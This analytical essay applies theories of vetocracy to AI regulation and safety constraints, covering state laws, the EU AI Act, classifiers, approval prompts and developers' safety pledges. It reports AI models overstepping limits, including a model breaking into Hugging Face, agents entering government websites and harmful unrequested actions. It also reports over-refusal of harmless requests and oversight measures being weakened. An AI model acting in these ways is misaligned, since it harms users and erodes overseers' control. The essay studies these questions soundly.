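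A made-up example shows how duplication among state laws could create room for a deal. Let 0 mean no regulation of AI and 10 mean very strict regulation. One veto player wants 2, another wants 8, and the state laws together amount to 6. If the players care only about strictness, they cannot agree on a replacement, because any move from 6 takes the law further from what one of them wants. Now suppose each dislikes duplication as much as a one-point move away from its preferred strictness. The first player then accepts any uniform law below 7 and the second accepts any above 5, so they can agree on a law between 5 and 7. If only the first player minds duplication, the second insists on more than 6, and the range shrinks to between 6 and 7. Duplication therefore makes a deal easier, but mostly on terms that favor whichever player minds it less.

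At the signing, Pritzker gave a simpler explanation for the absence of a federal law. He said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but were unwilling because many of them were captive to special interests (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The two explanations are compatible, since a lobby that wants no federal law needs only one veto player on its side. But much of the industry wants a federal law, provided that it overrides state laws, and has not yet got one.

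### Do the laws fit the definition of a kludge?

Teles published his theory more than a decade before these laws existed, and he was writing mainly about federal programmes, so testing the AI laws against his definition extends his argument. The closest published comparison among the sources on AI law is Dunne (2026), which argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws look like a deliberately coordinated set. California supplied the transparency rules, New York added an oversight office and faster incident reports, and Illinois added audits.

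Taken one at a time, these laws do not look much like patches on an old system. New York's amendments of March 2026 repealed the version that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed three months earlier and put a new text in its place. Colorado also repealed its first act instead of amending around it. California even cleared some ground, since SB 53 overrides local rules on the same subject that cities and counties adopted from 2025 onwards. (California thus did to its cities what it does not want Washington to do to California.)

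Taken together, the laws fit the definition better. No legislature designed the combination, each state added its layer without removing the others, and the California and New York statutes both make their duties cumulative with those under other laws. The laws also substitute for a federal law that does not exist. Even so, the shared definitions and coordinated layers that Dunne describes are more orderly than the accumulated programmes that Teles complains about.

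The costs are also fairly visible. The frontier laws mainly burden a few very large companies with lawyers, and New York bills those companies for its own expenses. It is harder for the public to see who is responsible. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymized annual totals. After a serious failure, four state offices might have received the same warning, and each could assume another was dealing with it. That would resemble the confusion over the New Orleans levees, but nobody yet knows whether it will happen.

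Governors in two states did win the kind of concessions that Teles expects veto holders to demand. In 2024 Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and the legislature based SB 53 on its recommendations. One version of SB 53 included annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, but the final law omits them.

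In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators had agreed to changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the changes included cutting the maximum penalties by nine tenths, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and any later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The legislature also replaced its own definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold.

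These concessions weakened the laws, but also reduced the duties they imposed and made them more alike. Teles would have expected the opposite, because his account depends on legislators who each protect a separate programme. A governor has a single veto over the whole bill and can ask for something coherent. There were also no old AI programmes to protect. The June 2026 House draft fits his theory better, because it combined pre-emption with audits and existing federal programmes. It ran to 269 pages, compared with 16 for SB 53, though this comparison is rough because the federal draft covered many more subjects.

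### Fifty trials or one national rule

Supporters of state regulation often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. AI law offers some support for this. Colorado replaced a broad law that it found hard to put into practice, and no other state had been bound by it. Illinois is about to try the audits that California dropped.

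Another defence is that the state laws already work as a single law. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national compliance standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states as everywhere else. *State AI Safety Laws*, from the accounting firm KPMG, suggests the same possibility. A developer could follow the strictest requirement on each point and ignore the differences.

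The two defences conflict. If developers follow the Illinois rules in all fifty states, researchers will have no unaudited companies of the same size to compare with the audited ones. A bad rule would also affect people in states whose legislatures never voted for it. The laboratory argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which apply to decisions about the residents of one state.

Critics of state laws have a similar difficulty. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that mandates are spreading from state to state, as when New York followed California on frontier models. Jones objects that the states are inconsistent. Both can be true of different laws, but the more closely states copy each other, the less inconsistent their laws are.

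There is some agreement on what a common rule would contain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules are converging on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI is a conservative think tank that usually prefers light regulation, so its support for these laws counts for more than a safety group's would.

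A federal law would not necessarily simplify matters. The moratorium of 2025 would have reduced the paperwork only by leaving the job undone, whereas Teles wants government to do the same job more directly. Under Trahan's floor, stronger state laws would survive, so a developer might have to obey a new federal law on top of those of California, New York and Illinois. It would also be hard to decide which state laws were stronger when one has a faster deadline and another protects whistleblowers better. That decision would probably fall to the courts, giving them another veto point.

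A uniform federal law that matched the strongest state rules would avoid both problems. But it would also stop states from going further if those rules proved too weak, and a gridlocked Congress might take years to improve them.

### What compliance costs

Jones says that inconsistent state laws can increase the cost of compliance but gives no figure. The CCIA represents companies that would pay those costs, and it wants a national law, so even a figure would need checking against another source. Law firms and consultancies publish many of the useful guides to these laws and also sell advice on following them. This makes them an early example of Teles's kludge industry, but their guides are not evidence that they caused the complexity.

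California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it. Under the two states' laws, a large developer will send California and New York about eight summaries of internal risks a year, unless it sets a different schedule. Reporting to the second state will add very little cost if both accept the same document, but will nearly double the cost if each wants its own analysis. From 2027, New York's charges to developers will show what the law costs the state to administer, but not what it costs the companies.

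When the European Commission proposed its own AI law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth around €170,000, or roughly 4 per cent, plus up to €7,500 for checking compliance. The Commission does not sell AI, but it was promoting the law and had a reason to hope for a low figure. Its estimate also covers products such as recruitment software and is little help in estimating costs for frontier models.

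### Europe's single law

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, a single regulation for all 27 member states. It bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, and adds separate rules for general-purpose models. If America's problems with AI law came mainly from having many legislatures, Europe should have avoided them.

The EU's AI Act avoided 27 different national laws, but it has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and national authorities share its enforcement with an AI Office in Brussels. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The technical standards companies would use to meet them were not ready, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would postpone those duties, for some products until August 2028. It also proposed giving the AI Office more of the enforcement to reduce the remaining fragmentation.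 The EU's institutions reached a political agreement on delay in May 2026, the same month Colorado replaced its own AI act.

The EU and Colorado have very different legislatures, but both tried to regulate high-risk uses of AI across many industries through risk assessments and documentation. Both backed down before the main duties took effect. California's law requires much less of developers and took effect on time. These cases suggest that a law's ambition affects its complexity at least as much as the number of governments involved does, although three cases are too few to establish this. The Parliament and the member states also both had to approve the EU act, so the EU is not an example of a government with few vetoes.

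A central law is easier to fix. The EU's institutions agreed on a delay for all member states about six months after the Commission proposed it. If California, New York and Illinois all found the same fault in their laws, each state's legislature and governor would have to correct it separately. But a mistake in a central law also affects everyone it covers at once, and European companies had spent two years preparing for duties that the EU then postponed.

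A single American law would still leave large developers with more than one regulator. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but none of the duties in the three American frontier laws.

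## Whether stacked safety constraints make AI systems less competent

The frontier laws mostly require developers to write plans and reports. The safety constraints that developers and their customers build into an AI system more directly affect what it will do for its users. Fukuyama was writing about governments, so his argument applies to these constraints only by analogy. If the analogy holds, each added constraint should make the system somewhat less competent, and the losses should build up because nobody removes the old constraints.

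### From a request to an action

Suppose a delivery company asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, to update its scheduling software. Up to five layers of constraint may affect what happens next.

The developer uses written principles to train the model to refuse some requests and to be careful with others. The company that deploys the model adds its own instructions, such as a rule against discussing customers' addresses. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests and answers for signs of misuse. The software that runs the agent may also ask a person for permission before the agent deletes a file or spends money.

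| Layer | Who controls it | Can it block an action? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The developer | Yes, if the model refuses, though it may only weaken the answer |
| Written principles | The developer | Not directly, but they guide the training |
| Deploying company's instructions | The company | Not directly, because they work only if the model follows them |
| Classifiers | Usually the developer | Yes, or they can send the request to another model |
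| Permission prompts | The user or the company | Yes, until a person approves |

Refusals, classifiers and permission prompts are veto points. An AI system's principles and instructions are more like the mandates Congress gives agencies, which can make the work worse without stopping it.

Users may not notice a constraint that only weakens an answer. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's plan to restrict the use of its new model, Claude Fable 5, to develop competing models. Anthropic would have made the answers less effective without telling the user, in an estimated 0.03 per cent of traffic. It reversed the policy within days. The policy's effects would have been hidden, like the costs Teles complains about, because a user who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was incapable or restricted.

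### Forty actions and five checks

Suppose the software update takes 40 actions, every action must pass five checks, and each check wrongly blocks a harmless action 0.1 per cent of the time. The update must then pass 200 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrongful block is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the checks stop about 18 per cent of harmless tasks of this length at least once.

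A bill usually faces each committee and chamber once, but an agent faces the same checks at every step, so longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. The checks would interrupt 86 per cent of harmless tasks that take 400 actions. To interrupt only 1 per cent of the 40-action tasks, each check could wrongly stop no more than about one action in 20,000.

If all five checks always made the same mistakes, they would interrupt only 3.9 per cent of the 40-action tasks. This is similar to Tsebelis's absorption rule, because a check that blocks only what another already blocks adds no obstruction. It also adds no protection, as in the series-screening model.

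An interrupted task can still succeed. If a person or a second model rescued four in five interrupted tasks, fewer than 4 per cent of all harmless tasks would fail.

Mistaken blocks are concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found Fable 5 refusing nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI calculated one score with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answering the refused questions, and another with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent, but lowered the score on the company's broad index of economically useful tasks only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. A delivery company might never encounter a block, while a biologist would encounter them constantly, so an average across all users describes neither of them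 well.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, or giving less help with it, because it triggered a safeguard. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. When developers train a model to reject harmful requests more often, it may also reject harmless ones that use similar words.

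Models differ greatly in how often they refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky, and found refusal rates from 0.26 to 40.70 per cent. One older model, Llama-3-8B, refused to create a website because it would feature debatable content.

The rate at which models refused harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate at which they complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). If safety always came at the expense of helpfulness, the models that refused more harmless requests should have complied with fewer harmful ones. This counts against a simple trade-off, but comparing models has the same weakness as comparing countries by their number of vetoes. A developer with better training methods may do well on both measures and still face a trade-off when deciding how cautious to make its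 own model.

*BioFirewall* (2026) illustrates how much the quality of a safeguard matters. It reports how often three Anthropic models declined to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 82.8 per cent of the toxins and 37.6 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76.4 per cent of the toxins and only 6.6 per cent of the harmless sequences, though the difference between the two models on toxins could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined almost nothing and let the toxins through. Opus 4.8 therefore made about a sixth as many mistaken refusals as Sonnet 5 with no clear loss of caution. Because the task was a safety check, every refusal left a sequence unscreened.

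Constraints can interact in ways that are hard for a deploying company to predict. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8 per cent of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4 per cent. Standing instructions to scrutinize requests made some models refuse more often than instructions to be helpful did, but in other models they made little difference or even reduced refusals for certain kinds of request.

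### When instructions multiply

Long lists of instructions can reduce competence even if no single instruction blocks anything. In July 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write business reports that included between 10 and 500 specified words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, reports that even the best model included only 68 per cent of the words when given 500. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then deteriorated quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. When the lists were very long, most errors were omissions.

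In a newer test, *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, along with their format and position in the prompt. According to Kutomanov's summary, with 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one. This seems much worse than the earlier result, but the measure counts only perfect answers. A model that followed each rule 95 per cent of the time, however many there were, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. At 99 per cent per rule, it would do so in 45 per cent. The result could therefore come largely from small errors adding up, as they do over an agent's 40 actions. The 68 per cent in the earlier test is better evidence that instructions crowd one another out, because it measures the share of individual instructions followed.

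Small error rates add up quickly, even over a short list of instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rate on 15 kinds of instruction, each tested alone. The average was about 90 per cent, ranging from 62 per cent for one kind of character limit to 100 per cent for including a title. If the errors were independent, GPT-4o would follow all ten instructions in a typical set only about a third of the time.

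In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested up to ten instructions at a time and found that conflict between them was an important cause of the decline in compliance as instructions were added. Fukuyama makes the same complaint about the Forest Service's conflicting mandates. Elder and colleagues used a method applied after the model has written its answer to improve compliance by up to seven percentage points with two instructions and up to four with ten.

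An unrelated constraint can also make a model worse at its main task. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 93 to 27 per cent when it also had to meet a requirement about the form of its answer. This is the most direct evidence here for a loss of competence, although the result is extreme and comes from a single model. When models forgot an instruction in other tests from the same study, repeating it at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent.

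Few of these instructions had anything to do with safety. But a safety rule competes for attention with every other instruction a model receives, and commercial agents receive many. The instructions in *AGENTIF* (2025), which come from real agent applications, average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions. If models fail mainly by omitting instructions, a company that adds a tenth safety rule may get an agent that works just as well but misses one of the other nine. A long list could then make a system less safe without making it less likely to act.

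Most of the models named in these tests are at least a year old, so the exact limits are a poor guide to current systems. Kutomanov's most precise measurement was of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which could apply about 37 word-replacement rules while getting 95 per cent of the replacements right. GPT-5 later passed about 78 per cent of dialogues graded on up to 20 criteria each. This suggests that better models can handle more instructions, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

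### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Classifiers add to computing costs and block some requests by mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which was trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In January 2026 Anthropic described a redesigned version that refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and added about 1 per cent to computing costs.

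These classifiers focused on a narrow range of dangerous requests, mainly about weapons. Fable 5, released in June 2026, was much better at hacking and biological research, and Anthropic gave it much broader classifiers. The company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

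Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a less precise biology classifier. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. In August, two months after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to detail which harmless uses were exempt, then retrained it. The number of biology requests sent to a weaker model instead fell by about 85 per cent, mostly because people could now ask Fable 5 about things like symptoms and laboratory results. Professional research in fields such as virology remained blocked.

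Interruptions from safeguards continued to fall. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of its coding tool to expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. The company recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, than for Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

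If the two reductions compound, Fable 5.2 interrupts cybersecurity work about a sixth as often as Fable 5 did at launch. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the reductions on different sets of products. Some of the improvement came from changing the rules rather than applying them more accurately, since Fable 5.1 was allowed to search for software vulnerabilities and Fable 5 was not. The number of blocks also does not measure whether more harmful requests got through, though Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as before.

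This record is strong evidence against the analogy with vetocracy. California took 55 years to exempt much urban housing from its environmental law, while Anthropic greatly narrowed a safeguard in two months. A single company controls all its classifiers and can remove one without the agreement of another veto player. It can also count what they block, and it loses business when they annoy its customers.

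However, safeguards can also restrict users more as models improve. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, which gives its developer a reason to add broader safeguards. Biologists faced many more blocks on Fable 5 in June 2026 than on Anthropic's models a year earlier, even though the company had become better at building classifiers.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic also sells its most capable model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos, to organizations it has vetted. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Any difference in their performance should therefore come from the safeguards, so comparing them isolates the effect of constraints better than any comparison available for governments.

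The clearest measured difference comes from the previous version. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the 66 tasks, which cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, is about cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. Opus 4.8 then took over those tasks and did them less well.

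The 5.1-point gap is equivalent to between three and four tasks. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between them has a standard error of almost three points if their errors are independent. Based on the scores alone, the gap could therefore be due to chance, although paddo concludes from the individual standard errors that it is real. Anthropic's explanation is more convincing than the statistics because the company can see which tasks its safeguards interrupted.

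Even with its safeguards on, Fable 5.1 scored almost 14 points higher than Fable 5, which had scored 42.0 per cent on the same test. The safeguards reduced users' gain from the new model on this test but did not eliminate it.

Fable 5's losses were larger on some other tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed itself. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. These were mostly science questions, which may have been harder, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the weaker model.

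Fable with its safeguards also measured slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two 5.1 models, as quoted by paddo. When a classifier diverted a request to the older model, that model sometimes answered it although Mythos would have refused. In Tsebelis's theory, an extra veto player never makes a change easier, but a classifier can make an answer more likely because it sends the request to another model instead of blocking it. Refusing outright would avoid this problem, but users whose harmless requests were flagged would get no answer.

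### Rules, judgment and the autonomy of officials

Developers disagree about how much a model should decide for itself. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, the written principles that guide the model's training, favors judgment over rigid rules in most cases but keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. (The rule lists behind the classifiers, which Anthropic also calls constitutions, are separate documents.) Anthropic argues mainly that rules cannot anticipate every situation, and that a model may follow a rule even when that defeats the rule's purpose. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder for a manipulative user to argue away.

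Microsoft puts more weight on obedience than Anthropic does. Its draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The two positions overlap, since Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine human oversight. They differ mainly over unforeseen cases, in which a model has to decide what a rule means or whether it applies.

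This is close to Fukuyama's question about bureaucratic autonomy. He would give skilled officials general mandates and bind incompetent ones with detailed rules. By that reasoning, developers should loosen the rules as their models improve. The over-refusal and instruction tests offer some support for this. In the over-refusal tests, a model that rejects a question about stopping a computer program is reacting to a word rather than to the purpose of the request. In the instruction tests, long lists of rules lead to omissions.

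The biology classifier improved when Anthropic made its rules more detailed. The first version blocked almost all biology questions, which was simple but unfair to many users. Anthropic then added a long list of exemptions that let most ordinary questions through. Bernstein defended the exemptions in complicated laws on similar grounds. Detailed rules seem to cause less trouble in a separate classifier, which decides only one question, than in the instructions of an agent that must also complete a task.

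Fukuyama's advice to give skilled officials more freedom also assumes that they are loyal. A skilled model may still use its freedom badly, and its skill makes it more useful to criminals. Anthropic therefore put its broadest safeguards on its most capable model, the reverse of Fukuyama's advice. Anthropic gives more latitude to vetted security and biology organizations, so the latitude depends on who is asking as much as on the model's judgment.

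Microsoft's rule need not make a model incompetent if someone with authority can lift a constraint that gets in the way, as Pennsylvania's governor did after the highway collapse. An agent that stops and reports the obstacle gives its user the chance to do the same. This works well when someone is available to answer, but an agent that is mistakenly blocked at midnight may do no work until morning.

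Developers have a further reason to make some decisions in advance, because a model's mistakes are repeated at scale. Officials with poor judgment affect only the cases they handle, while a model with the same fault repeats it for every customer who uses it. A bad rule spreads just as widely, as biologists found when Fable 5 came out, but a developer can usually find a faulty rule more easily than the source of a model's bad judgment.

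## Whether constraints on AI get bypassed

People have a reason to bypass a safeguard that interrupts their work. Fukuyama fears that voters who tire of procedure will choose a leader who ignores it, but they can only do so at an election. Someone using an AI system can click through a warning within seconds without reading it, and a developer can rewrite a safety rule it imposed on itself.

### Approving without reading

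Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93 per cent of the prompts according to an early figure cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

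Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

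The testers were not working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how careful people are with files they value. Anthropic also had a product change to justify. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, because they had just as little to lose at the start.

Asking people to review more commands made them less accurate, which conflicts with the assumption in Sah and Stiglitz's screening model that each reviewer's accuracy stays the same however many proposals arrive. The reviewers also caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

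A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks turned off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point turned them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team customers, but large companies had to opt in. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the manual prompts return. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, Claude took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. Users chose their mode, so differences in the kind of work they were doing may explain some of this gap.

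People rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests to take a single action. Human approval may stop being a useful check when people are asked hundreds of trivial questions instead of a few important ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Other tools and other models

Friction can also lead people to build or find another tool. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a company whose engineers hated the approval prompts but couldn't skip them because of security and legal concerns. One engineer had a side project to screen commands and send sensitive ones to a person. He dropped it when Anthropic released its own classifier.

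Employees often use AI tools that their employer has not approved. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 per cent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. This is weak evidence that people are bypassing restrictions, because many employers offered no AI tool at all. Employers also have reasons to restrict these tools. Samsung banned them on company devices in 2023 after staff put confidential code into ChatGPT. To find out whether bans push employees towards unapproved tools, researchers would have to compare the change in the use of such tools after a ban with the change over the same period at similar companies without one.

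There is even less direct evidence that refusals make people switch to less restricted models. A 2025 study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, found that role-play accounted for about half the use of models with downloadable weights. Looser content filters may attract these users, but the models are also cheap and easy to customize. Most role-play is also harmless, so this traffic is weak evidence of which models dangerous users choose.

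### Safety promises under competition

Developers have a stronger reason than users to avoid a safeguard, because a rival may overtake them while they comply. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

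Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Their complaint has some force even if Anthropic's argument is right, because the company expected competitors when it made the promise, and a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, compared with four in the preceding 29 months. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but a promise is weak if the company that made it can change it this often.

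OpenAI changed its rules after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. In August the company paused about two weeks of training and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It also made closer monitoring mandatory when training its most capable models, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing required.

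In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by entering government websites without authorization. It paused training of its most advanced models and held back a finished one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

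OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI also argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

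These gates did hold back training and a release, so self-imposed safeguards can have some effect despite competition. But OpenAI acted after embarrassing incidents, and it decided for itself when the new protections were good enough. The pause may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could have freed some computing power for existing customers.

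### What a six-week delay buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei considers this substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, yet nine months later it chose to delay under competition that was no weaker.

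Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run may slow AI progress very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, although the forecasters think the true effect is slightly larger. The postponement does not cover research, so Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep working on improvements in the meantime.

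Amodei has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for AI capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Lifland expects this to have more effect if Anthropic does it for every model, because the waits accumulate. He estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the same group to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would use the previous model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse.

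Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. It would certainly buy society little time to prepare, but a six-week delay could still serve the purpose Anthropic gave for it. If engineers use the delay to make the model's weights harder to steal, the weights will be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would. The forecasts don't capture this benefit because they measure only how long capabilities are delayed.

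### The comparison with government

For Fukuyama's argument to hold, the people with vetoes must have interests of their own, they must be hard to overrule, and their vetoes must be hard to repeal. The burden of the vetoes must also fall largely on others, and failure must lead to more rules. How many of these conditions apply to AI depends on who imposes the constraint.

| Feature of vetocracy | Safeguards in one company | Several regulators | Rival developers |
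|---|---|---|---|
| Veto holders have their own interests | Partly | Yes | Yes, but they can block only a joint slowdown |
| Nobody can easily overrule them | No | Yes, for the developer | Yes, unless governments intervene |
| The veto is hard to repeal | No | Usually | Each company keeps it until a government takes it away |
| Others bear much of the cost | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Failure brings more rules | Yes, but the rules need not cause more failure | Too early to tell | Only within individual companies so far |

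The vetocracy analogy is weak inside a single company, where safety staff and product teams may want different things but answer to the same leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The developer also bears much of the burden of its own caution, through computing costs and lost sales, though users bear some of it too when their harmless requests are blocked.

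OpenAI's two rounds of new rules look most like Fukuyama's loop, but there is no sign that the added rules caused the next failure, as the loop requires. The model in the Hugging Face breach lacked the monitoring, so the problem was a missing check rather than too many checks. When its permission prompts failed, Anthropic removed most of them, which a government caught in the loop would find difficult.

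For an AI company, the more likely danger is too few checks, the opposite of vetocracy. Cox and McCubbins would call such a company decisive but not resolute, since it can drop a safeguard as quickly as it adopts one. The Stuart kings had a similar problem, because lenders could not rely on their promises to repay. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, which Amodei supports, could make a company's promises more believable by checking whether it keeps them, and they would not need a veto to do so.

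The comparison fits several regulators much better. Each has its own voters or superiors, a developer cannot overrule any of them, and much of the cost falls on companies and their customers. Their requirements can also accumulate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the EU's AI Act, overlaps with the Preparedness Framework and may define catastrophic risk differently. Like Trahan, Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That would leave state rules in place, though states can repeal their own, as Colorado's early retreat from its first AI act shows.

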